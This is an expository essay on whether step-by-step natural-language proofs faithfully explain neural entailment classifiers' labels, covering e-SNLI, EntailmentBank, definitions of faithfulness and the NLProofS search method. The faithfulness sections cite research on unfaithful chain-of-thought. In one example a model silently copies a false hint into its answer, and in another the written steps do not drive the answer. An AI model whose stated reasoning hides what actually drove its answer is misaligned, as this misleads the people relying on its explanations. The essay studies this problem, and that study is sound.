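# Whether step-by-step natural-language proofs can faithfully explain neural entailment decisions

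## What is an entailment decision, and what does a written proof of one look like?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. A person or program labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* if neither holds. Neural networks now do this well, but they return a label without a reason. Other systems can write a chain of sentences leading from the premise to the hypothesis. Such a chain explains the label only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what the label depended on. Whether a chain can be faithful depends partly on what a classifier decides and what counts as a proof.

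### From two texts to three scores

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives an example of each label. "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck". "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". "Two doctors perform surgery on patient" is neutral towards "Two doctors are performing surgery on a man", because the patient may or may not be a man.

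The truck example shows how loose the standard is, since a person can lean over a truck without touching it. Entailment in this field covers whatever "a person would typically infer", a phrase that *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) takes from earlier work on the task. An NLI label therefore records an ordinary reader's judgement, made with ordinary background knowledge, and a logician could dispute many of these labels.

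A neural classifier takes in the two texts and puts out one score per label. The baseline in Camburu's thesis, a recurrent network, reads the texts separately. It turns the premise into a vector *u* and the hypothesis into a vector *v*, each of 4,096 numbers, then joins *u*, *v*, their absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and their elementwise product into one long vector, from which a few further layers compute the label. More recent classifiers usually start from a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a classification layer converts the network's internal state at the first position of the text into scores. If the scores are *s*(E), *s*(C) and *s*(N), the standard way to turn them into probabilities is

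p(y) = exp(*s*(y)) / [exp(*s*(E)) + exp(*s*(C)) + exp(*s*(N))]

and the label with the highest score wins. Nothing else comes out. Even the order of the three scores differs between released models. The software in *StepGap* (2026), a checker for reasoning steps in question answering, has to work out which score stands for entailment by pairing "A cat is an animal" with itself and seeing which number is largest.

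### SNLI and the explanations people wrote for it

Much of the research on explaining these labels uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and others released in 2015. It holds about 570,000 pairs, and the premises are photograph captions. Crowd workers, who saw the caption but not the photograph, wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the labels are about equally common. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists the standard split as 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for development and 9,824 for testing.

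In 2018 Camburu and three co-authors created e-SNLI by adding human explanations to the whole SNLI corpus. Workers saw the premise, hypothesis and label, marked the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation that used them. Each training pair has one explanation, and each development or test pair has three. About 11% of the first batch only inserted the whole premise and hypothesis into a template such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", and workers rewrote those. When Camburu graded a random thousand of the explanations, 9.6% were wrong. The error rate was highest (19.5%) on entailment pairs, where workers often gave half the argument or just paraphrased. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) cites a later audit by Valentino and others, which found that the explanations express a valid logical relation only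 60% of the time. The two figures probably differ because an explanation can make a sensible point without stating a valid inference.

The explanations also have a recognisable form. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, noticed that they largely follow templates that go with the label, although nobody had asked the workers to use any. The list runs to 28:

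| Label | Templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13 | "X is a type of Y"; "X implies Y"; "X must be Y" |
| Neutral | 6 | "not all X are Y"; "just because X does not mean Y" |
| Contradiction | 9 | "cannot be X and Y at the same time"; "X is the opposite of Y" |

It is not certain how much of e-SNLI the list covers. The available figure, 97.4%, is for sentences that a model trained on e-SNLI wrote for the SNLI test set, and it counts any sentence that either fitted a template or contained a "not". The evidence for the human-written sentences is indirect. Camburu trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right on 96.83% of the test set. An e-SNLI explanation therefore almost always reveals its label, and a program that has learned the usual phrasing for each label can produce an explanation that sounds appropriate.

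Explanations that fit a template can still be informative. "A dog is an animal" fits one, but it may be exactly the fact a reader needs. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, argues that this kind of structure may be natural to the task and advises researchers to embrace it where it is.

Another worry is that the workers were justifying a label somebody else had already chosen. In *LiveNLI*, the dataset used in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators chose the label themselves and then explained their choice. The ten explanations for each pair of sentences often supported more than one label. Evidently, people can easily find good reasons for a label even when it is open to dispute.

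### From one sentence to a proof

Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish free-text explanations, which can be worded freely, from structured ones, which must follow a set form. e-SNLI's explanations are free text. Its explanation for the truck pair is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) treats such a sentence as an extra premise that, together with the original premise, entails the hypothesis. On this reading, the explanation supplies a missing fact and leaves the inference to the reader. This works well when only one fact is missing. When three or four are missing, one sentence has to combine them or leave some out.

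A written proof is a chain or tree of sentences that starts from the premise, adds facts where needed, and ends at the hypothesis. Each step draws a single conclusion from one or more cited sentences, and is valid if the conclusion follows from them. In *PROVER*, Ghosal, Aditya and Choudhury (2023) give an example about a dog and a frisbee. Their program finds such proofs by searching through candidate sentences. The finished proof, written in order, reads as follows.

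| No. | Sentence | Status | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dog jumping for a frisbee in the snow. | premise | – |
| 2 | A frisbee is a plastic toy. | added fact | – |
| 3 | A dog is jumping for a plastic toy in the snow. | inferred | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Snow comes down in cold weather. | added fact | – |
| 5 | A dog is jumping for a plastic toy in cold weather. | inferred | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Dog is an animal. | added fact | – |
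| 7 | An animal is jumping for a plastic toy in cold weather. | inferred | 5, 6 |
| 8 | An animal playing with a plastic toy in cold weather. | hypothesis, inferred | 7 |

Most readers will accept every line, but some steps are better supported than others. The step from dog to animal always holds, while the step from snow to cold weather is weaker because snow can lie on the ground on a mild day. The last step turns "jumping for" into "playing with" without citing a fact. A stricter author would have added that a dog leaping after a toy is playing with it. The order is also partly arbitrary. The three substitutions (frisbee, snow, dog) do not depend on one another, so they could come in any of six orders and support the label equally well.

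### What a proof has to satisfy

Ghosal and colleagues write a proof of hypothesis *H* from premise *P* as a sequence of sentences Y₁, …, Yₘ. Each sentence is either an added fact or an inferred conclusion, and the sequence must meet further conditions.

A proof is correct if every sentence is a general rule or something the premise entails, and the hypothesis follows from the premise together with the sentences in between. It is minimal if the proof up to any given sentence contains nothing that sentence does not need, and no sentence is a near-copy of the one before it or a compound that splits trivially into simpler ones. The sentences are in order if each draws only on earlier ones.

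Their own examples show how a proof can fail. In one, the premise describes a man with his eyes closed playing a flugelhorn into a microphone, and the hypothesis is that a man plays an instrument with his eyes closed. The intermediate sentence is "The gentleman is listening to music". That is a fair inference from the premise, but the hypothesis does not follow from it, so the proof fails the second part of correctness. In another, the premise has customers browsing in a market, and the hypothesis is "People are shopping". The proof goes through "A group of people are shopping" and then "There are a bunch of people shopping". Both sentences are acceptable, but the second only repeats the first.

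Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions lack the guarantees of a formal logic, and in their study human judges assessed the finished proofs. The conditions also concern only how sentences relate to other sentences, so a proof could meet them all for a pair that no classifier had ever seen. Ghosal and colleagues assume that an *ideal* NLI system would reach its label through a series of intermediate conclusions, but a network that maps two texts to three scores need not work that way.

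### Contradiction, and the trouble with neutral

A proof of contradiction is an ordinary entailment proof that ends with the negated hypothesis, ¬*H*. This works because if the premise and hypothesis cannot both be true, the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true, so the premise entails ¬*H*. In the stick example, the adult holds a stick, and someone holding a stick is not empty-handed, so it is not the case that the adult is walking away empty-handed. The proof doesn't need to establish whether the adult is walking away, because refuting one part of the hypothesis is enough.

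Everyday contradictions often need unstated assumptions too. Wiegreffe and Marasović reproduce an SNLI pair whose premise describes a white race dog running on the track and whose hypothesis describes him running around his yard. The pair is labeled a contradiction, and the human explanation is that a race track "is not usually in someone's yard". The premise implies that the hypothesis is false only if both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment, and even then the inference is uncertain because the explanation says only what is "usually" true. A careful proof would list these assumptions among its added facts.

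The neutral label is a harder case. Let *K* stand for the background facts a proof may use, and read ⊢ as "there is a proof from the left side to the right side". The labels then come out as

- entailment: *P*, *K* ⊢ *H*
- contradiction: *P*, *K* ⊢ ¬*H*
- neutral: neither of these proofs exists.

One good proof is enough to establish entailment or contradiction, but no such proof establishes neutrality. If a program looks for a proof of *H* and a proof of ¬*H* and finds neither, the pair may be neutral, or the program may have missed a proof. The answer also depends on *K*. In classical logic, adding a fact never invalidates an existing proof, but it can easily change the label of a neutral pair. For example, adding that the patient is male makes the surgery pair an entailment.

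Ghosal and colleagues concede that their conditions are "hard to define" for neutral pairs, and they generate intermediate sentences for these pairs only as extra training data for a classifier. Sia and colleagues note that neutral has no counterpart in classical predicate logic, so they use free logic, a variant in which a formula may lack a truth value. This lets them represent neutral with a symbol but still doesn't provide a derivation. Highlighting words in the input doesn't explain neutral pairs either because, as Wiegreffe and Marasović argue, missing information can't be highlighted.

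One can justify a neutral label without such a proof by describing one situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false, and another in which both are true. The e-SNLI explanation for the surgery pair, "Not every patient is a man", covers the first situation and leaves the second implicit. This kind of argument is reasonable, but it consists of a pair of counterexamples rather than a chain of steps leading to a conclusion. Since the labels in SNLI are balanced, about a third of the corpus is neutral and so cannot have proofs in the sense of Ghosal and colleagues.

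### Two sources of proofs

Anyone who wants to train or test a proof-writing system needs examples of proofs, and the main datasets obtain them in very different ways.

RuleTaker (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) and ProofWriter (Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark, 2021) use synthetic data. A program makes up a small set of facts and rules in logical form, works out what follows, and prints everything as simple English. In a typical step given by Ghosal and colleagues, Bob is green and all green people are rough, so Bob is rough. The content is deliberately nonsensical, so a model can't rely on knowledge of the world. The program that writes each puzzle also solves it, so the data includes correct proofs. With finitely many facts and rules of this simple kind, a program can list every derivable statement and so establish which statements have no proof. Under a closed-world convention, those statements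 count as false. There is no such list for photo captions. Ghosal and colleagues see no clear way to extend the method to unrestricted premises and hypotheses, where the relevant facts are open-ended.

EntailmentBank, a dataset by Dalvi and colleagues, contains 1,840 trees about grade-school science, written by three trained student annotators. Each tree shows how a hypothesis follows from simple facts. The hypothesis restates an exam question and its correct answer as one declarative sentence. One step, for example, combines "Eruptions produce ash clouds" and "Ash blocks sunlight" into "Eruptions block sunlight". The annotators were told to make one inference per step and to include all the knowledge a young child would need, and a second author reviewed each step. The trees contain 5,881 steps, or 3.2 on average. Half have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17. In a sample of 100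 steps, about a third required applying a domain-specific rule, while others replaced a term with a related one or merged two facts into one sentence.

Annotating this carefully took around 600 paid hours, about 20 minutes per question. At that rate, trees for all of SNLI would take roughly 186,000 hours, although its caption pairs are simpler than science questions and would presumably go faster. Every tree in EntailmentBank ends in a correct answer, so the dataset covers only entailment, one of the three labels, and contains no proofs of a negated hypothesis.

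Neither source supplies ready-made proofs for everyday premise and hypothesis pairs. Ghosal and colleagues therefore trained on single inferences and used a search program to join inferences into chains. They took the training inferences from SNLI, RuleTaker, EntailmentBank and a dataset of inferences from specific to general terms and vice versa.

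## When does a proof explain a model's label, and when does it only justify it?

The conditions that Ghosal and colleagues set for a proof concern only sentences, so anyone could put the frisbee proof beside an "entailment" label from any network and call it an explanation. The proof would justify the label, because it gives good grounds for accepting that label. To explain why the network produced the label, the proof would also have to describe the network accurately.

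### Convincing, valid, faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In one common design, a separate text generator trained on human explanations comments on a model's decisions. It learns to write plausible explanations, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing explanation beside it for the program's real grounds. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

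Whether a proof's steps are valid is a separate matter. One proof from Ghosal and colleagues' program starts with "a person in a green robe", turns the person into a woman, and then the woman into a girl. Neither step is valid, but a hurried reader could easily accept both, especially since the final conclusion, that a person in a robe sits on a couch, is correct.

A faithful explanation can also be a bad argument. If a classifier wrongly labels a pair as entailment, nobody can write a valid proof of that label from true facts, so an accurate account of the error must contain a false fact or a bad step. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on the correct labels, because we need to interpret wrong predictions as well as right ones. If we accepted only sound proofs as explanations, we couldn't explain the errors, which are often what people most want explained.

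We also can't find out whether an explanation is faithful by asking people. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model relied on.

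### The same proof beside two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers label the frisbee pair, whose premise is "A dog jumping for a frisbee in the snow" and whose hypothesis is "An animal playing with a plastic toy in cold weather". The meaning classifier has a dictionary of which expressions imply which others. It returns "entailment" if each part of the hypothesis follows from something in the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. Here it finds four links: "dog" to "animal", "frisbee" to "plastic toy", "snow" to "cold weather", and "jumping for" to "playing with". The counting classifier counts the distinct words that the two sentences share. It returns "entailment" if there are at least two, and "neutral" otherwise. This pair shares exactly two, "a" and "in".

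Both classifiers return "entailment", and the proof is equally good support for either label. But it describes the meaning classifier fairly well and the counting classifier not at all. Small edits to the premise bring out the difference:

| Premise | Words shared with the hypothesis | Meaning classifier | Counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog jumping for a frisbee in the snow. | a, in | entailment | entailment |
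| A robot jumping for a frisbee in the snow. | a, in | neutral | entailment |
| A dog jumping for a frisbee in the sun. | a, in | neutral | entailment |
| One dog jumping for one frisbee amid the snow. | none | entailment | neutral |
| A dog jumping for a frisbee. | a | neutral | neutral |

Whether a proof is valid depends on the proof, the pair and the background facts, while whether it is faithful also depends on the classifier. If we swap the classifier for another that gives the same label, a valid proof stays valid but may no longer be faithful. So validity cannot establish faithfulness, and neither can plausibility, since readers see the same text in both cases.

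The threshold of two words is artificial, and with a more sensible one the counting classifier would get this pair wrong. It would still get many others right, such as "A person in a green robe sits on a couch with a blanket" and "A person in a robe sits on a couch", where every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Trained classifiers pick up similar cues, though rarely such crude ones.

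These two classifiers may disagree on other inputs, but even models that agree on every input can reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume such models must reason alike. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) gives a counterexample using models that do arithmetic modulo 97, where −1 becomes 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model writes the intermediate line 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96. A *stepwise* model computes the answer from the intermediate line, while a *skip-step* model computes it from the original expression without using that line.

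If both models write correct lines, they produce identical text for every possible question, so we have to overwrite the intermediate line, rather than edit the question, to tell them apart. If we change that line to 30 − 19, the stepwise model answers 11, while the skip-step model still answers 96. For a system that writes its proof before its label, we therefore need to test changes to the proof steps as well as to the input.

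### Conditions for a faithful proof

These cases suggest that a proof is faithful to a classifier's label on a given pair if it meets three conditions:

1. When someone removes a reason that the proof cites, the label changes.
2. The cited reasons suffice for the label.
3. The proof leaves out nothing decisive.

Researchers who study highlighted words already measure something like the first two, which they call *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. In the tests that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes, a researcher deletes the highlighted words to see whether the model's confidence drops (comprehensiveness), or keeps only those words to see whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency).

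*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets similar conditions for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Each step must matter, and a step doesn't matter if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. The answer must depend on the steps, and the steps must include every critical cause. In one example, a model correctly calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm as 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides sum to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The earlier steps are still correct, but they no longer account for the answer.

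Barez and colleagues also ask for soundness, meaning that the steps should follow the standards of good reasoning. They concede that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness doesn't seem necessary, at least for explaining labels. The counting classifier produces its label because the sentences share two words. That is no reason to believe anything about an animal or a toy, so it can't be a step towards the hypothesis, and no valid proof is faithful for this classifier.

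With the meaning classifier, the frisbee proof passes the removal condition, since replacing the snow with sun, or the dog with a robot, changes the label. It narrowly fails on sufficiency, because the classifier also needs the link from "jumping for" to "playing with", and the proof cites no fact for that link.

Deleting a reason can give a different result from replacing it. In the last row of the table, "in the snow" is deleted instead of replaced, and both labels change. The counting classifier's label changes only because the deletion removed the word "in". A researcher who used only deletion would wrongly conclude that this classifier relies on the snow.

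Language models make such tests even harder. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that unnatural text can trigger behaviour unrelated to the missing content. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after all the words that express one are removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. They accept that this last result can count against the explanation, since it shows that the model could predict the label without the words the explanation identified.

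Added facts such as "A frisbee is a plastic toy" raise a further difficulty because they don't appear in the input, so a researcher cannot delete them from it. The researcher can instead change the premise so that the fact no longer applies, for example by giving the dog a wooden stick to jump for, or try to alter the network's internal state.

A proof can pass a sufficiency test and still be incomplete. Suppose a version of the meaning classifier returns "neutral" whenever the premise is longer than fifteen words. A sufficiency test that cuts the premise down to the cited words will never trigger this limit. But if we append "while two children in red coats watch from the porch" to the premise, the label changes even though every cited reason is still there. An ordinary proof would never mention the limit, because its sentences describe the scene rather than the length of the text. Completeness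 is also the hardest condition to verify, since nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a network's output.

### When several proofs are valid

Ghosal and colleagues observe that proofs for a single pair can vary widely in wording, logic and length. Some of this variation is harmless. The meaning classifier needs all its dictionary links, but in no particular order, so the six orderings of the frisbee proof's substitutions describe it equally well. Barez and colleagues' definition allows this, since it requires only a simplified causal model that gets the important parts of the internal computation right.

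A valid proof can fail to explain a model's label when other valid proofs cite different reasons. In a variant of the earlier stick example, the premise is "An adult sits on a bench, holding a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". One proof of the contradiction relies on posture (someone who is sitting isn't walking) and another relies on the hands (someone who holds a stick isn't empty-handed). Both are valid, and most people would accept either. If the classifier responds only to the hands, the posture proof is a false explanation of its label.

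The classifier might also respond to both the stick and the posture, with either one enough for the label. Removing the stick then changes nothing, because the posture still produces "contradiction". The hands proof fails the removal condition even though it cites something the classifier uses. To detect this, a researcher has to remove the reasons separately and then together. A complete explanation would mention both reasons and say that either was enough. Leaving one out makes the explanation worse but the justification better, because a proof of the negated hypothesis needs only one reason, and including both would break Ghosal and colleagues' rule of minimality.

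A program that writes proofs has to choose among candidate proofs, and the most valid or most natural one won't necessarily match how the classifier reached its label.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Few explanations would meet these conditions if they were read strictly. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will diverge from it on some inputs, which a determined critic can find. They complained that researchers kept using counterexamples to prove one method after another unfaithful, and they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful *enough* for some practical use. The answer could differ between models and tasks, so a method might be adequate for film reviews but not for question answering. It could also differ between regions of the input space, down to a single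 example and its neighbours. They left the exact measure for others to work out.

A natural way to start testing a proof is to make small edits to a single pair and measure how often the proof correctly predicts the new label. On the four edits in the table, the frisbee proof predicts the meaning classifier's label every time. It predicts the counting classifier's label once, on the deletion, and only by accident.

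Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build a definition on this idea: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Their observers, which are other language models, see a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predict the model's answer to the second question with and without the explanation. If *A*₀ is their accuracy without it and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

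(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 70% to 80%, for instance, scores one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The average scores for the five model families fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and it was consistent enough to support this. Still, roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained. The borrowed explanations may have been accurate by luck, if models from different families use similar criteria, or perhaps any sensible argument for an answer helps an observer predict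 what the model does next. Either way, a good score doesn't show that an explanation came from the process it describes.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* stresses that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so no measure can compare an explanation with it. In the same thesis's experiments, training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not reliably improve its results on others. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we know which test produced it.

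### What different papers mean by "faithful"

The literature on proofs and reasoning chains uses the word in several ways, and some of them don't concern explanation at all.

In its weakest sense, "faithful" means that the answer follows from the steps. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) uses this definition and separately calls a chain "truthful" if the system accepts its statements when asked about them. Wang and colleagues define a similar property, consistency-based faithfulness, which requires the written steps and the answer to match the correct ones. A skip-step model can pass that test perfectly, so they also define a stronger version based on interventions.

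Other authors require that the program compute the answer from the steps. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) calls a system faithful if its computations mirror the standard definition of logical validity. It defines a step as a set of selected statements *s* and a conclusion *i*. A sequence of steps is *connected* if every selected statement comes from the given context or an earlier conclusion. A connected sequence is *valid* if each *i* follows from its *s*. A text could meet both conditions however it was produced, so the claim of faithfulness depends on the system's design. The model that draws each conclusion receives only the selected statements, not the question, so it can't aim at a particular answer. The model that selects the statements does receive the question.

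*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into symbolic steps and a deterministic program, such as a Python interpreter, computes the answer from them. The answer therefore depends on the steps, but we still don't know why the language model wrote these steps and not others. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test any claim that a system is interpretable by design applies here too.

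"Faithful" can also describe a translation. Systems that use autoformalisation, the machine translation of sentences into logical formulas, need formulas that keep the meaning of the original. *Logic-LM* (2023) claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the formula for "jumping for a frisbee" meant "holding a frisbee", a theorem prover could produce a valid proof about a situation the original sentence doesn't describe.

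A proof explains why a classifier gave its label when it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, meaning that it reflects what happened inside the model. One way to try to achieve this is to compute the label from the proof's steps. It is worthwhile for other reasons that a proof preserves the meaning of the sentences and that the answer follows from its steps, but a proof that has nothing to do with the classifier can meet both conditions.

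### The case for justification alone

Perhaps none of this should matter to someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A reader who has checked every step of a valid proof, and the facts it adds, has good reason to accept the label, even if the counting classifier produced it. Similarly, a referee of a mathematics paper checks the proof without asking how the author came to believe the theorem.

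Herrewijnen and colleagues defend a version of this view. They doubt that a language model's explanation of its own answer reflects real introspection, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer and without access to information about that process. They suggest treating such explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical system, for example, could lay out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. On this view, having several valid explanations for one decision is an advantage, since different models can produce different arguments.

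It would also be odd to hold machines to a standard that people often miss. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) points out that human explanations may omit crucial causes, misdescribe the person's reasoning, or aim mainly to convince. We still find other people's reasons useful, partly because we can check them ourselves.

The argument for justification works only if people check the proofs. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. The argument therefore supports only valid proofs, not merely plausible ones. Proofs for NLI are easier to check than most explanations because their steps are short and usually about everyday things. Neutral labels benefit less because they have no proof to check.

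Herrewijnen and colleagues still want explanations to be faithful. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. This seems too strong, since someone who has verified the frisbee proof can safely rely on its conclusion. But the claim is right about actions that depend on the classifier itself. A developer fixing a classifier's errors, a judge deciding whether a program used improper grounds, and anyone deciding whether to trust the next label all need to know what the labels depend on. Someone who reads the frisbee proof beside the counting classifier's label will correctly learn that the hypothesis follows, but they will be wrong if they infer that the label would change with a robot in place of the dog.

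## How does a search procedure find a proof?

A program that writes proofs does two jobs. It produces candidate steps, and it chooses which of them to keep.

### Writing with the hypothesis in view

A fine-tuned language model usually generates the candidate steps, each time taking a few sentences as input and producing a conclusion. The program's designer must decide whether to include the hypothesis in that input too. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes how either choice can go wrong.

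If the input includes the hypothesis, the model tends to invent steps that lead to it. One hypothesis in EntailmentBank is "The next new moon will occur on June 30". EntailmentWriter, a program by Dalvi and colleagues that writes a whole tree in one pass, cited the facts that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase returns 28 days after it last occurred. From these it concluded that the next new moon will occur "28 days after June 2". Neither fact mentions June, but 28 days after June 2 is June 30, so a reader who knows the hypothesis could easily miss the gap. Yang and colleagues compare such steps to the excuses of a person trying to justify a decision.

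A model that isn't given the hypothesis can't direct its inferences toward it, but it also can't select the useful conclusions. With 25 facts, there are 300 pairs and 2,300 triples to combine, and most of what follows from them is irrelevant to the question. The step-by-step version of ProofWriter lists every inference it can make, then looks for the hypothesis among them. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) object in *FaiRR* that this produces many inferences the proof never uses.

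Their own program, FaiRR, splits the work between three models. One selects a rule and another selects facts to go with it, and both receive the hypothesis as part of their input. The third writes a conclusion from the selected rule and facts alone. The hypothesis therefore affects which sentences FaiRR combines but not how it words the conclusion, much as in Creswell and Shanahan's system. On synthetic puzzles that need up to three steps, FaiRR gave the right answer with an exactly correct proof 98.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues suspect that withholding the hypothesis works less well in unrestricted English, where each step has far more possible conclusions.

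### How NLProofS builds a proof

Yang and colleagues kept the hypothesis in the input and trained a separate model to detect invented steps. Their program, NLProofS, takes a hypothesis and a list of facts and returns a proof tree.

The step generator is T5, a language model that maps text to text, fine-tuned on steps from existing proofs. Given the hypothesis, the facts and the proof so far, it generates several candidates for the next step, each with a likelihood. Simple rules discard malformed candidates, such as a step that cites a conclusion the proof doesn't yet contain.

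The verifier is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer often used for classification. It takes a single step as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The input includes the hypothesis only when the hypothesis is the step's conclusion, so the verifier can't score other conclusions higher for leading towards it.

Training a verifier requires both valid and invalid steps, but EntailmentBank has only valid ones, so Yang and colleagues created invalid ones automatically. They deleted premises from valid steps or swapped a premise for a similarly worded sentence from the list of facts. They also made steps whose conclusion copies a premise, because generators often produce these when they fail to combine their premises. For RuleTaker, they negated the conclusions of valid steps.

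These examples are easy to produce but imperfect. A step is still valid if the deleted premise was redundant, and a copied conclusion follows from its premises even though it doesn't advance the proof. The verifier's score therefore measures a mixture of validity and usefulness.

NLProofS averages the generator's likelihood and the verifier's score to get a score for the step. It then scores each conclusion *u*, drawn from premises *v*₁, …, *v*ₗ, as

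score(*u*) = min(score of the step, score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₗ))

The given facts score 1, and the proof's score is the score of its hypothesis, which equals the lowest score of any step. Adding steps does not by itself lower the score. Five steps at 0.9 give a proof score of 0.9, whereas multiplying them would give 0.59. Yang and colleagues describe taking the minimum as one simple option.

The search works on a graph that holds every sentence derived so far, each with its score and the best step found for it. The search begins with a quick proof, built by taking the generator's top-ranked step at each point. In every later round, the program picks a partial proof from the graph at random, generates next steps from it and scores them. If a step's conclusion is new, the program adds it to the graph. If the graph already contains the conclusion with a lower score, the program replaces the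 old step with the new one and updates everything that depends on it. Otherwise, it discards the new step. The search stops after the first round that doesn't change the graph.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the hypothesis is "Eruptions can stop plants from growing", and the program has four facts:

- F1: Eruptions produce ash clouds.
- F2: Ash blocks sunlight.
- F3: Plants need sunlight to grow.
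- F4: Lava is melted rock.

The scores below are made up, but the arithmetic is that of NLProofS.

| Step | Generator | Verifier | Average | Score of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: F1 and F3, so the hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: F1 and F2, so "Eruptions block sunlight" | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C: F1 and F4, so "Eruptions produce melted rock" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
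| D: B's conclusion and F3, so the hypothesis | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Step A is the quick proof. It goes from ash clouds to plants without using the fact that ash blocks sunlight, and it gives the hypothesis a score of 0.50. The next round produces B and C and adds their conclusions to the graph. In the round after that, the program happens to pick a partial proof that contains B, and generates D. With D, the hypothesis would score min(0.89, 0.83, 1) = 0.83, so D replaces A. If the following round brings no improvement, the program returns B and D as the proof. Step C stays in the graph but is not part of the proof, because neither B nor D uses its conclusion.

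The sound proof wins here only because of the verifier. On the generator's likelihoods alone, the jump in A would score 0.80 and beat the sound proof, at 0.70. If the program later found a better way to derive "Eruptions block sunlight", scoring 0.95, the hypothesis's score would rise to 0.89, because D would then be the weakest step.

The minimum rule also prevents circular proofs. A conclusion never scores higher than any of its premises, so using it to re-derive one of those premises can't raise that premise's score, and the program ignores the step. The search can still stop too early, however. The program picks partial proofs at random, so one unlucky round can end the search when a better proof could still be found.

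### What search added on EntailmentBank

EntailmentBank's distractor task supplies 25 facts, including all those in the annotators' proof tree and some irrelevant ones. A proof counts as complete only if its whole tree matches the annotators' tree. In 2022, NLProofS reached 33.3%, against 27.7% for the best earlier program, MetGen, which had used extra training data. EntailmentWriter reached 20.9% with a model of the same size and 25.6% with one about fifteen times larger. When the facts had to come from a corpus of 12,000 sentences, NLProofS reached only 6.9%, slightly below MetGen's 8.6%.

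Search contributed only a small part of the gain on the distractor task. When Yang and colleagues had their own model write the whole proof in one pass, it completed 27.1% of the proofs. Writing one step at a time raised this to 31.8%. Search guided by the verifier added the last 1.5 points, which is about the standard deviation between runs.

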